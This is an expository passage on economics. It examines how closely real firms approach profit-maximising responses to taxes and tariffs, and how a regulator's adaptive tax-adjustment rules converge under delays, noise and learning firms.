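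| Company | Potential gain per hour | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | 37% |
| City of San Antonio | $1,241 | 23% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | 6% |

Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that companies with large stakes came close to maximising profit. Reliant fits this conclusion, but TXU owned more capacity and scored half as high. The scores also cover only the auction. If every company did as well as possible on its private contracts, the average company earned 80% of its potential profit overall.

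The weak bidders charged too much. In one typical auction, Guadalupe could produce extra power for $28 per megawatt-hour but offered none until the price reached $33. It could have improved using the information available about its rivals. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule that assumes rivals will repeat their bids from three days earlier, which the companies could reconstruct from published data. The rule would have earned the average company $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the best possible schedule.

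These mistakes raised costs for the whole market. On the days with complete data, meeting the auction's demand cost 27% more than it would have if all companies had bid their true costs. Large companies' use of market power caused about a fifth of the excess, and most of the rest came from small companies that priced cheap plants out of the auction. A regulator that assumed best responses would have looked for market power and missed the small companies' mistakes, which added more to the cost.

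The cost of trading may have justified ignoring the auction for some small companies, but not for all. One market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple trading desk costs $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The running cost alone comes to $114 for every hour of the year. The city utility of Denton could gain at most $31 an hour, so ignoring the auction made sense for it, but Guadalupe was giving up more than $2,200 in the hour studied. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, extrapolated such figures to a full year and found that bidding well would have earned each company between $4.3 million and $37.4 million more than staying out, which is enough to pay for a trading desk.

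Hortaçsu and Puller estimate that scores rose with experience, but only by about 10 percentage points a year. At that rate, Guadalupe would need some seven years to catch up with Reliant. The later study of 99 auctions from the market's second year found no substantial learning. Companies offered about as much capacity as they had in the first year, and only Reliant achieved more than half of its potential. Competition did not quickly remove the weak bidders either, since only one of the companies had changed hands by 2005.

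Hortaçsu and colleagues explain the differences with a cognitive hierarchy, a model that ranks companies by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. A level-0 company does not think about its rivals. A level-1 company assumes that all its rivals are at level 0 and chooses its best response. A level-2 company expects its rivals to be a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and higher levels follow the same pattern. Larger companies were at higher levels, and the manager's education had a smaller effect. In a presentation of the work, they contrast a large company, whose trader had spent five years in energy trading, with a small city utility, whose trader had spent two years on a trading desk and 22 years in system operations.

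A regulator also needs to predict how companies will respond to a shock. When a nuclear plant shut down for two months, the high-level companies recognised that they now had more market power, but the low-level ones did not. The cognitive hierarchy model, estimated without data from those months, predicted profits during the shutdown better than a model in which every company best-responds.

For the two price-setting firms in the earlier example, a tax of 3 should raise both prices from 4 to 6. A level-1 firm expects its rival to stay at 4, so it charges 5.50. A level-2 firm expects its rival to charge between 4 and 5.50, so it charges between 5.50 and 5.88. In the earlier calculation, firms passed through such prices on the way to equilibrium. Firms that reason only one or two steps ahead stay at these prices, so the price rise remains smaller than the regulator predicted.

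### Four years to settle in a new UK market

Texas companies could stay out of the auction and still make most of their money. A British reform shows how long firms took to learn a new market when more of them were paying attention. UK power stations provide frequency response, small and rapid changes in output that keep the grid close to 50 hertz. Until November 2005 they had to do this at an administered price. The reform let them set their own price for each generating unit once a month.

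Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018), in *Just Starting Out*, followed the bids for six years. The average price rose from £3.1 per megawatt-hour to £7.2 by February 2007, then fell to £4.8 by May 2009. It stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 for the rest of the period, which ended in October 2011. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to learning, because demand and the set of competitors barely changed before mid-2009.

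Firms started from very different guesses. The power stations Barking and Seabank bid so high that they priced themselves out of the market, while others started low and raised their bids gradually. Drax, the largest supplier, raised its bids sharply in late 2006 and early 2007. Barking and Seabank then cut theirs and took much of its business. At the end of 2007, Drax tried a higher bid for exactly two months, then lowered it again when no other firm followed.

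The market took three and a half to four years to settle, even though the grid operator published all the bids and firms had more than 40 monthly rounds to learn from. While prices were falling, Nash equilibrium predicted bids noticeably less accurately than models in which firms forecast their rivals' bids from recent ones and gradually learn how sensitive demand is to price. Those models resemble Cournot's backward-looking rule, but the bids in this market converged rather than cycling.

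A regulator that evaluated the reform in February 2007 would have found that prices had risen by about 130% since the first bids. From the middle of 2009, the increase since the first bids was between 40% and 65%.

### Retail chains that charge the same everywhere

Supermarkets have decades of experience and detailed sales records, but most American chains ignore much of that information when they set prices. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) examined weekly prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores between 2006 and 2014. They estimated how sensitive shoppers at each store were to price, then compared the store's actual prices with those that would have maximised profit.

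If demand has a constant elasticity of η, the best price is

p = cost × η/(η − 1).

In a typical chain, the price elasticity η is about 2.22 at stores with less price-sensitive customers and 2.81 at stores with more sensitive ones. The profit-maximising prices are then 1.82 and 1.55 times cost, a difference of 17%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that actual prices differed by 0.4%. The median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by adapting its prices to each store. When a store moved from one chain to another, its prices changed sharply to match the new owner's, although its customers stayed the same.

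Interviews with managers and consultants suggested two explanations for uniform pricing. Managers may stick to familiar practice, or they may worry that customers would resent paying more than people in the next town. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that habit matters more. If the worry about customers matters more, uniform pricing could be more profitable in the long run than it looks in weekly sales data.

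Uniform pricing can hide the effect of a local tax. Suppose a chain has 100 identical stores, each with demand of 10 − p and a cost of 2 per unit, and a city with five of them introduces a tax of 2 per unit. If the chain priced each store separately, it would raise the price in those five from 6 to 7. If it sets a single price, it treats the tax as an average cost of 0.1 per unit and raises the price everywhere to 6.05. A city that compared its five stores with the chain's others would then conclude that the tax had no effect on prices.

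### How fast tariffs and sales taxes reach the shops

The United States imposed broad new tariffs in 2025. *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, 2025) follows the daily prices of about 359,000 products at five large retailers. Prices of imported goods rose by about 2% within days of the announcement on 4 March. Most of the goods on sale had probably entered the country before the tariffs applied, so retailers were responding to costs they expected to pay.

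The rest of the increase took months. By October, imported goods cost 6.2% more than earlier trends implied, and the tariffs that importers actually paid averaged 23.8%. Cavallo and colleagues put pass-through, the increase in the retail price as a share of the tariff, at 24% after seven months. The comparable figure for the 2018–19 tariffs was below 5% after a year. They suggest that the 2025 tariffs had more effect because they were larger and covered more goods.

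A pass-through of 24% does not show that retailers failed to maximise profit. A tariff applies to the import price, but the shelf price also covers rent, wages and the retailer's margin. Cavallo and colleagues calculate that shoppers paid up to 43% of the tariff bill if imports make up half of a retailer's costs. The monopolist in the earlier example maximises profit by passing on 50% of a tax.

The speed also depends on whose prices the regulator looks at. In *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026) estimate a total pass-through of 26%, including the effect on goods made in America. About two-thirds came quickly, through the prices of imports. The rest took nine to twelve months, as American producers paid more for imported parts and raised their markups because foreign competitors had become more expensive. A measurement after one quarter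 would include most of the effect through import prices but little of the effect through American producers' prices.

Prices may also respond differently when a tax falls. Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues (2017), in *What Goes Up May Not Come Down*, found that prices respond about twice as much to rises in value-added tax (VAT) as to cuts. They followed Finnish hairdressers through a 14-point cut that the government later reversed, and found similar results across all VAT changes in the European Union between 1996 and 2015. The gap lasted for several years and increased profits, so slow adjustment does not fully explain it. It was also more common among firms with low profit margins. Researchers at VATT, a Finnish economic research institute, concluded that the usual forecasts exaggerate how much a VAT cut increases consumer spending.

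This asymmetry is a serious problem for a regulator that learns by experiment, because the price then depends on past taxes as well as the current one. If the monopolist raises its price from 6 to 7 under a tax of 2 and reverses only half of the increase when the tax ends, it charges 6.50 with no tax. The response p∗(τ) is no longer a function of τ alone, and a tax that the regulator has withdrawn still affects the result of the next trial.

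In Canada, by contrast, most of the price increase disappeared within months of the country removing its tariffs. It had imposed 25% tariffs on many American goods in March 2025, and it removed most of them on 1 September. Cavallo, Kryvtsov and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Impact of Canadian Retaliatory Tariffs*, compared the affected products with Canadian goods in categories without tariffs. The tariffs had raised prices by 6% after 105 days, but by the end of December the affected products were only 1.2% more expensive than they would otherwise have been. Grocers took about a month to reverse the increase, while one seller of household goods still kept at least half of it at the end of the year. The price effect was larger where shops labelled products as "Tariffed". The labels may also have made it harder to keep prices up once the tariffs had gone, because they gave shoppers a way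 of noticing the change that hairdressers' customers lacked.

Americans may get less relief on prices. After the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs in February 2026, Rogelberg (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs economists did not expect prices to fall much soon. In November, Lin (2026) reported in *Shoppers helped pay Trump's tariffs* that Target, Best Buy and Kohl's had booked $387 million in benefits from tariff refunds in one quarter. Walmart and Target said they were cutting prices.

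### When it pays to leave a price alone

A firm that does not change its price may still be maximising profit, because changing prices takes staff time and can annoy customers. N. Gregory Mankiw's *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles* (1985) is the classic treatment of these "menu costs". The monopolist shows why even a small cost can matter. If it keeps its price at 6 under a tax of t, it loses

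t²/4

per period compared with its best price. A tax of 2 costs it 1 per period, but a tax of 0.5 costs it only about 0.06. Suppose that changing the price costs 1. A tax of 0.5 then has to last more than 16 periods before a new price pays for itself. A regulator that tests small changes for short periods, as many learning methods do, could see no response at all and wrongly conclude that firms do not care about the tax.

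Expected duration matters for another reason when a firm does change its price. It may be stuck with the new price for a while, so it has to allow for costs in later months. Suppose that a firm gets the chance to change its price in 10% of months, chosen at random. The chance that today's price will still apply k months from now is 0.9ᵏ, so the firm gives that month's costs a weight in proportion to 0.9ᵏ. A tariff that lasts T months then receives a share of the total weight equal to

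1 − 0.9ᵀ.

This is 72% for a one-year tariff and 98% for a three-year one, so the firm's price increase should be about 36% larger for the longer tariff. Cavallo and colleagues get 34% in a version that also discounts future costs.

They tested this in a survey of 205 Canadian firms in September 2025. Firms that read about a one-year tariff said they would pass on 59.4% of the cost, while those that read about a three-year tariff said 79.8%, or 34% more. The close match is partly luck, since the difference has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points. The tariff was also hypothetical, and its duration explained only 3% of the variation in firms' answers.

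Actual prices moved the same way, though. On 2 April 2025, the United States announced tariffs on most of the world. Canada's tariffs on the products in the study did not change, but the announcement made a long trade war seem more likely. At one appliance retailer, the estimated effect of Canada's tariffs on prices rose from slightly below zero on 1 April to 7% on 3 April. At least half the increase disappeared in early May, when the Canadian government published exemptions for some importers.

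Firms can therefore respond differently to the same tax depending on how long they expect it to last, even if they never try to influence the regulator. If the regulator revises its policy often, firms learn to expect another change soon. The regulator then measures their response to a tax they expect to be temporary, which may be much smaller than their response to one they expect to be permanent.

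### Responses that the regulator did not model

Firms can also change things other than the price. The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study by Liang Bai and colleagues on the earlier tariffs on Chinese goods. Pass-through was 14% for products that kept the same barcode, but 44% when measured by price per unit of weight, mainly because retailers replaced old products with new ones. If a $5 box shrinks from 500 to 450 grams, its price per gram rises by 11% though its shelf price stays the same.

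Firms can redesign some products quickly. *Lessons From Empirical Work on Market Dynamics* gives the example of commercial trucks, which manufacturers assemble from interchangeable parts and can therefore redesign at little cost. It warns that predictions that leave out this kind of response can be badly wrong, even in the very short run.

US health insurers complied with a rule on profit margins without lowering their premiums. The Affordable Care Act set a minimum medical loss ratio, which is the share of premium income an insurer spends on medical care. The minimum is 80% for individual and small-employer plans and 85% for large-employer plans, and insurers that fall short must pay rebates.

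Suppose an insurer charges 100 and spends 72 on care. The regulator expects it to cut the premium to 90, so that spending on care is exactly 80% of the premium and the insurer keeps 18. But the insurer could instead leave the premium at 100 and let spending on care rise to 80, for example by bargaining less hard with hospitals, and keep 20. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that spending on claims rose almost one for one with an insurer's initial shortfall. This spending rose by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, and premiums did not change.

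These insurers may well have been maximising profit. The regulator mistakenly treated medical costs as fixed, although the rule gave insurers a reason to let them rise. The simulated insurers in MarketSim cannot respond this way, because their costs per customer are fixed and they choose only prices.

### Where the assumption comes close

The best-response assumption is most accurate when finding a good price earns a firm much more than it costs. Drax earned about £100 million from frequency response over six years. In 2006 it hired a trader specifically for that market, and within a year its revenue there had more than tripled, although part of the increase came from a general rise in prices.

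Frequent feedback helps only if the firm has someone to study it. The Texas auction ran every hour, and firms could see the combined bids two days later. Several told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had worked.

Firms are also more likely to respond as the models assume when they have few prices to set. Drax had to choose only six bids a month, one for each generating unit. The median food chain in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's data has 66 stores, so if each sold all 1,365 products in the sample, the chain would have about 90,000 prices to choose. Chains seem to get their general price level roughly right. When stronger demand justifies a 10% higher price, one chain charges about 8% more than another, but a store charges less than 1% more than another store in the same chain. A regulator can therefore put more trust in a predicted response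 to a nationwide tax than to a tax in one city.

Stable rules let firms apply what they have learned. From mid-2009, the frequency response market faced more disturbances, as fuel prices rose and more power stations competed. But firms had been bidding under the same rules for more than three years, and they adjusted quickly. Doraszelski and colleagues found that a Nash equilibrium predicted bids in this period about as well as the best learning models. It would probably not predict as well for firms that face a new tax formula every quarter, even if their costs and customers stayed the same.

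## When does a regulator's repeated adjustment settle down?

Firms respond most predictably to rules that stay the same, but a regulator that does not know their costs may have to correct its policy as it goes. *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies* (Vossler, Suter and Poe, 2013) traces this approach to the economist William Baumol, who suggested in 1972 that a regulator could set a pollution tax, see how much firms emit, and keep adjusting the tax to bring emissions closer to a target. A year earlier, Baumol and Wallace Oates had warned that it was unclear, even in theory, whether these adjustments would converge. Convergence depends on how far the regulator moves the tax each time and how soon firms respond.

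### A pollution tax with a target

Vossler and colleagues used the following example in a laboratory experiment. Four identical firms each earn a marginal profit of 300(20 − x) when they emit x units, so without a tax each emits 20 and the total is 80. Under a tax of τ per unit, a myopic firm emits until its marginal profit equals the tax. Total emissions are then

X = 80 − τ/75.

The regulator wants total emissions of 48, which requires a tax of 2,400. It does not know the profit function, so it applies the adjustment rule

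next τ = τ + α(X − 48),

where α is the step size and the tax cannot fall below zero. The tax rises when emissions are above the target and falls when they are below it. It can come to rest at a positive rate only when emissions are exactly 48.

If firms respond promptly, a tax that is 75 too low leaves emissions 1 unit too high, and the rule then raises the tax by α. Each adjustment therefore multiplies the error in the tax by 1 − α/75. The error shrinks when this factor is between −1 and 1, that is, when α is between 0 and 150. The table shows the tax in each period, starting from 1,200.

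| Period | α = 12.5 | α = 75 | α = 120 | α = 150 | α = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 2,400 | 3,120 | 3,600 | 4,080 |
| 3 | 1,567 | 2,400 | 1,968 | 1,200 | 48 |
| 4 | 1,706 | 2,400 | 2,659 | 3,600 | 5,693 |
| 5 | 1,821 | 2,400 | 2,244 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,918 | 2,400 | 2,493 | 3,600 | 5,760 |

At α = 75, a single adjustment corrects the whole error. At 12.5, each adjustment removes a sixth of the remaining error. In the experiment, participants could choose only whole units, and Vossler and colleagues calculate that myopic firms would reach the target in the 13th period. Between 75 and 150, the tax overshoots, but by less each time. At 180, it overshoots by more each time until it hits zero, then alternates between 0 and 5,760.

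The regulator can find the right tax without knowing the firms' profits, but to choose a safe step size it needs to know roughly how strongly emissions respond to the tax. The limit of 150 is twice the tax increase that cuts total emissions by 1 unit. If four more firms of the same kind entered the market, total emissions would respond twice as strongly and the limit would fall to 75. A step size of 100, which worked well with four firms, would then make the tax swing more and more widely.

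A small step size also helps when measurements are noisy. Suppose the regulator measures total emissions with a random error that has a standard deviation of 4 units. At α = 75, the regulator passes the whole error on to the tax, which keeps fluctuating around 2,400 with a standard deviation of 300. At α = 12.5, the errors partly average out and the standard deviation is about 90, but the regulator takes much longer to correct a bad starting point.

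### Firms that respond a period late

Now suppose that firms need a period to change their production, so this period's emissions depend on last period's tax. Write e for the error in the tax. The rule becomes

next e = e − (α/75) × (last period's e).

To find out whether the error dies away, try a solution in which it grows by a constant factor r each period. The factor has to satisfy

r² − r + α/75 = 0.

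Both solutions are smaller than 1 in size only if α is below 75. The delay therefore halves the limit, and the step size that was ideal for prompt firms no longer works at all. At α = 75, starting from a tax of 1,200 and emissions of 80, the market goes through this cycle:

| Period | Tax | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 80 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 64 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 32 |
| 4 | 3,600 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 32 |
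| 6 | 0 | 64 |
| 7 | 1,200 | 80 |

In period 2, the regulator sees emissions of 64 and raises the tax again, although the tax of 3,600 is already too high. By the time firms have cut their emissions below the target, the tax has reached 4,800.

The swings are expensive, even though emissions average exactly 48 over the cycle. Cutting emissions from 20 to 12 units costs a firm 9,600 in profit before tax, and the cost rises with the square of the cut. Over the cycle, the cost averages 14,400 per period, 50% more than if the firm emitted a steady 12 units. A regulator that looked only at long-run average emissions would miss this extra cost and think the policy was working.

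If firms respond promptly but the regulator uses last period's emissions, the effect is the same, because the equation for the error is identical. With both delays, the limit on the step size falls to about 46, and with three periods of delay in total it is about 33. With a step size of 12.5, the adjustment still settles down when the delay is eight periods.

If firms respond one period late and the regulator adjusts the tax every period, the error shrinks fastest with a step size of α = 18.75. The tax halves its distance from the target of 2,400 each period, going from 1,200 to 1,800, 2,100, 2,250 and 2,325. The regulator can reach the target sooner by waiting between adjustments. If it keeps the tax at 1,200 for two periods, emissions fall to 64, and a step size of 75 then takes the tax to 2,400 in period 3. But the regulator must know how long the delay is to do this, whereas a small step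 size works for a range of delays.

### Firms that adjust gradually

Firms may also start responding at once but take several periods to finish. Suppose that each period they close a fraction λ of the gap between their current emissions and their best response. The limit then depends on which tax they respond to. If they see the current tax, the rule is stable when

α < 75(4 − 2λ)/λ.

If they see only last period's tax, the limit is 75 for every λ.

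| Share of the gap closed each period, λ | Limit on α, current tax | Limit on α, last period's tax | Fading of swings per period at α = 75, current tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 75 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 75 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 1,050 | 75 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 2,850 | 75 | 5% |

Firms that see the current tax are therefore harder to destabilise if they adjust slowly. They respond only a little to each tax change, but part of the response arrives before the regulator moves again, so the regulator can see that the tax has started to work. When firms see only last period's tax, a lower λ makes their response weaker but longer-lasting, and the two effects cancel out at the stability limit.

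A stable policy can still be intolerable if firms face dozens of periods of swings before the tax settles. With λ = 0.1, α = 75 and a starting tax of 1,200, the tax climbs to about 8,400 in period 7, falls to zero, reaches a second peak of about 3,800 in period 28, and eventually settles.

In this market, then, delay threatens stability more than sluggishness does. A small enough step size is stable in every case above, but it isn't always necessary, since the regulator can correct the whole error at once if firms respond promptly.

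### Two-timescale convergence

The example has one tax, a straight-line response and no competition between the firms. General results cover more complicated markets by making the regulator much slower than the firms. The best known is a 1997 theorem that Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates. In round k, the firms' actions x and the policy τ change as follows:

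next x = x + aₖ[h(x, τ) + noise]

next τ = τ + bₖ[g(x, τ) + noise]

The functions h and g describe the direction in which the firms and the regulator want to move, and aₖ and bₖ are their step sizes. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Both step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The players can then travel any distance they need to, while the noise averages out.
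- The regulator's step size shrinks faster, so that bₖ/aₖ goes to zero.
- If the policy stayed fixed, the firms would settle at a single equilibrium from any starting point. This equilibrium changes at a limited rate as the policy changes, a property that mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity.
- If the firms were always at that equilibrium, the regulator would settle at a single policy from any starting point.

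The functions h and g must also be Lipschitz, the noise must average zero, and actions and policies must stay bounded. The firms and the regulator then converge with probability 1 to that policy and the firms' equilibrium under it. The policy is almost constant while the firms adjust, so they have almost finished adjusting to it whenever the regulator updates it.

Proving that actions and policies stay bounded often takes separate work. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves boundedness instead of assuming it, under general conditions and with noise that can depend on its own recent past. The key step is to show that the largest value the slow player has reached so far limits how large the fast player's value can become.

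The theorem guarantees convergence only in the long run, which can take a very large number of rounds. Suppose that the firms' step size in round k is 1/k^0.6 and the regulator's is 1/k^0.9, which the theorem permits. After 1,000 rounds, the regulator's step size is still an eighth of the firms', and it does not fall to a hundredth of theirs until about round 4.6 million. As its step size shrinks, the regulator also becomes less able to respond when the firms' costs change, so in practice it would need to stop shrinking its step size at some point and accept some permanent fluctuation.

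Borkar also considers firms that never settle under a fixed policy. A slow regulator then responds to the average of their behaviour over time. Several averages may be possible, so the result narrows down where the policy can go but does not guarantee that it converges.

The four quantity-setting firms described earlier show how average output can mislead a regulator. They jump straight to their best responses, whereas Borkar's firms take ever smaller steps, but a slow regulator would average their output in the same way. Under a tax of 2, each firm alternates between 0 and 3 units, an average of 1.5, while its equilibrium output is 1.2. Suppose the regulator wants a total output of 4.8, which a tax of 2 would achieve in equilibrium. It sees an average total of 6, so it raises the tax until the average falls to 4.8, which happens at a tax of 3.2. The tax is now steady, but it is 60% too high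 and the firms are still cycling.

In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) apply the two-timescale approach to a leader that adjusts its action based on the action's total effect, including the follower's response. The follower improves its own result step by step. Both players' objectives must have continuous second derivatives, and the leader must learn more slowly than the follower.

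In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the only stable resting points of the leader's process are local Stackelberg equilibria, where no small change would help the leader. Regulation is rarely zero-sum, because a better policy can benefit both consumers and firms. For games that aren't zero-sum, Fiez and colleagues prove convergence only to stable resting points, which need not be Stackelberg equilibria. They also show that a leader that starts close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium is likely to get near it in a limited number of steps, but a regulator that starts with a poor policy has no such assurance.

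### Taxes based on externalities

The pollution tax rule is only as good as the target the regulator chooses. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that finds the best outcome for society without the regulator having to choose a target. It uses each firm's externality, the part of its action's effect on society that the firm does not bear.

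Let firm i choose xᵢ and pay a tax of pᵢ per unit. Its private cost before tax is ℓᵢ (for a firm that makes a profit, this is minus the profit), and the cost to society as a whole is Φ. The externality is the difference between the two marginal costs:

eᵢ = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ − ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ.

In each round, the regulator moves the tax a fraction β of the way towards the current externality:

next pᵢ = (1 − β)pᵢ + βeᵢ.

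The tax stops changing when pᵢ = eᵢ. In equilibrium, each firm's marginal private cost plus its tax is zero, or ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ + pᵢ = 0. Replacing pᵢ with the externality cancels the private cost and leaves ∂Φ/∂xᵢ = 0, so no small change by any firm can reduce the cost to society. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that Φ is strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), so this outcome minimises that cost. A similar argument covers firms at the edge of their permitted range.

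In the pollution example, suppose that another unit of emissions does 50X of damage when total emissions are X. The regulator can calculate this externality without knowing anything about the firms' profits. The rule settles at a tax of 2,400 and emissions of 48, where the marginal damage equals the tax. If firms respond promptly, each round multiplies the tax's error by 1 − 5β/3, so the tax converges for any β between 0 and 1.

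It also converges for any such β if firms respond one period late. This rule replaces part of the old tax each time, whereas the target rule adds each new correction to the old tax, so errors last longer. If the damage were three times as steep, however, this rule would converge only for β below ⅔ if firms responded promptly, and below ½ if they responded one period late.

The rule can even find the large subsidy from the monopolist example from sales and the slope of demand, without knowing the firm's cost. To sell one more unit, a monopolist selling q units must cut its price a little on all of them. Buyers gain what the firm loses on those units, so the benefit that the firm ignores is worth q per extra unit. The regulator therefore moves the subsidy towards current sales until the two are equal at 8, the best subsidy for a regulator that cares only about the total gain from trade.

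The method does not cover the regulator that cared only about consumers and chose a tax of 2.67, because that regulator's objective includes tax revenue directly and the method requires Φ to depend only on what firms do. Maheshwari and colleagues leave objectives that include the tax to future work. In markets where firms affect one another's profits, the regulator may also need to know each firm's marginal cost or profit at its current output, which real firms seldom disclose.

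### Where a gradient-based regulator gets stuck

Maheshwari and colleagues compare their rule with the more common approach of following the slope of social cost with respect to the policy. Their counterexample has two roads between the same two places and one unit of traffic. The travel time on each road equals the traffic on it, so total travel time is lowest, at ½, when traffic splits evenly.

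If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, every driver takes the cheaper road and total travel time is 1. A small change to either toll changes no driver's route, so the slope of total travel time is zero and a regulator that follows that slope never changes the tolls.

The externality rule still works, because drivers on the crowded road delay one another whether or not they respond to a small toll change. Suppose the tolls start at 2 and 0 and β is 0.5. All the traffic is on the free road, so the regulator raises that toll to 0.5 and cuts the other to 1. A quarter of the drivers now take the more expensive road. After one more round, both tolls are 0.625 and the traffic splits evenly. The tolls then fall gradually to 0.5.

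Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the process converges to its resting point under much the same conditions as Borkar. Firms may use any learning rule that leads to the Nash equilibrium when the taxes stay fixed. That equilibrium must be unique and Lipschitz in the taxes. The regulator must adjust the taxes more and more slowly relative to the firms' learning, and the taxes must return to their resting point when firms are always in equilibrium.

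With a single tax, the last condition fails if raising the tax by 1 raises the externality by more than 1, because each increase then leads the regulator to make a larger one. The pollution example easily meets the condition, since a higher tax cuts emissions, which reduces the externality. For general traffic networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence only for tolls that start close to the best ones, and only if drivers use every route that is tied for cheapest.

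### Learning firms' costs while steering them

A regulator could also use the firms' responses to estimate their costs and calculate the tax directly. In the pollution example, suppose the regulator knows that marginal profit falls in a straight line as emissions rise, but not how steeply. It tries a tax of 1,200 and sees each firm emit 16 units, then tries 3,600 and sees 8. Marginal profit therefore falls by 300 per unit, and a tax of 2,400 leads each firm to emit 12 units. Two observations are enough if firms respond promptly and there is no noise.

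With noise, the regulator learns most from taxes that vary widely, but most of those taxes are bad policy. Researchers measure the loss from learning as regret, the total amount by which the regulator does worse than one that knew the firms' costs from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round goes to zero.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for participants whose costs do not depend on one another's actions. The regulator switches between random taxes, which reveal the costs, and the best tax according to its current estimates. Regret is the squared distance between what participants do and what the regulator wants, summed over all rounds. After t rounds, it is at most proportional to t^(2/3) log t.

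*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), by the same authors, extends the method to competing participants. The regulator assumes that each participant's marginal cost is a polynomial in everyone's actions, with unknown coefficients. Each round, it checks whether it has enough information for the number of rounds so far. If not, it draws a random tax for each participant, observes their responses and updates its estimates. Otherwise, it sets the taxes implied by its estimates. It ignores any response at the edge of the permitted range, such as a firm shutting down, because a slightly different tax might not have changed it.

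Regret in this version is the sum of the squared gaps between the actual and the lowest possible social cost. Both regret and the number of rounds with random taxes grow at most in proportion to √t log t, where t is the total number of rounds. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the regulator would set random taxes in about 9% of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4% of the first million. These rates suit electricity prices that change every few minutes much better than taxes that change once a quarter. Ten simulation runs with three participants matched the predicted rates.

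Vasileiou and colleagues also consider noise that changes the responses themselves, for instance because participants' costs vary from round to round. Ordinary regression then gives biased estimates even with unlimited data. To correct this, the regulator issues each random tax three times. It uses one response to check that participants are well inside their permitted range, and combines the other two so that their independent errors cancel out on average. The regret rates stay the same, but regret is now relative to an ideal regulator that faces the same noise. The noise has to be bounded, and participants need a wide enough range of possible actions.

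Pollution often builds up, so this year's emissions affect later years. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to such settings and tests it on simulated pollution that crosses borders. The regulator announces payments for a whole season of several periods, observes what happens with some noise, and updates its estimates. It always adds a random element to the recommended payments and shrinks it over time, instead of alternating between random and recommended payments.

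They prove that the average regret per season goes to zero, and so does the average net budget, the difference between the taxes the regulator collects and the subsidies it pays. The speed depends on n, the number of quantities needed to describe the state of the environment. The random element has to shrink more slowly when n is larger, because it reaches the data only through the participants' responses and the environment's own dynamics. The best rate that the theorem gives for regret after H seasons is roughly

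1/H^(1/(2n+1)).

Halving this bound takes 8 times as many seasons with one stock of pollution, 32 times as many with two, and 2,048 times as many with five. The bound is an upper limit, so the regulator may learn faster in practice.

Zhang and colleagues describe no-regret methods as working on a single timescale, because learning and steering happen in the same loop. The regulator can adjust quickly only because these papers assume that participants reach equilibrium at once. If the firms in the pollution example responded one period late, a regulator that tried taxes of 1,200 and then 3,600 would see each firm emit 20 and then 16 units. It would conclude that marginal profit falls by 600 per unit and set a tax of 6,000, which would stop all emissions.

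### Why threshold taxes fall outside these results

The convergence results for particular policy rules all assume that firms have a single equilibrium that changes gradually with the policy. A tax with thresholds can violate both parts of the assumption. It can make a firm's best price jump, and the two price-setting firms described earlier have no pure-strategy equilibrium at some rates and more than one at others.

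Making the regulator slower does not solve the problem. Suppose that it adjusts firm A's tax on the lowest fairness bracket to reach a fairness score of 0.30:

next tax rate = tax rate + α(0.30 − fairness).

Fairness is 0.08 when the rate is below about 4.05% and 0.55 when it is above. No rate produces the target of 0.30, so the rule never stops adjusting the rate. With α = 0.01, the regulator raises the rate by 0.22 percentage points whenever it is below the threshold and lowers it by 0.25 points whenever it is above. The rate stays close to 4.05%, but the firm's price keeps jumping between 5.54 and 3.25. A smaller step size would make the rate vary less but would not reduce the price swings. The regulator could stop the price swings by never lowering the rate, but then it could not correct a rate that had become too high.

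Replacing the steps with a smooth schedule does not guarantee a smooth response. If the regulator taxes firm A at a rate of s(1 − f), where f is the firm's fairness, and gradually raises s, the price still drops abruptly from about 5.6 to 3.1 when s passes roughly 8%, because the firm's profit has two peaks even without a tax. To rely on a smooth response, the regulator would need to know about firms' demand as well as its own tax schedule.

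Borkar's extension does not require a unique equilibrium, but firms must still adjust in a direction that changes gradually with the policy and with other firms' actions. A firm that jumps to a new price when its rival crosses a threshold violates this requirement. Vasileiou and colleagues' list of open problems includes marginal costs that do not change smoothly and games with several equilibria or none.

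## What if the regulator's model of the firms is wrong?

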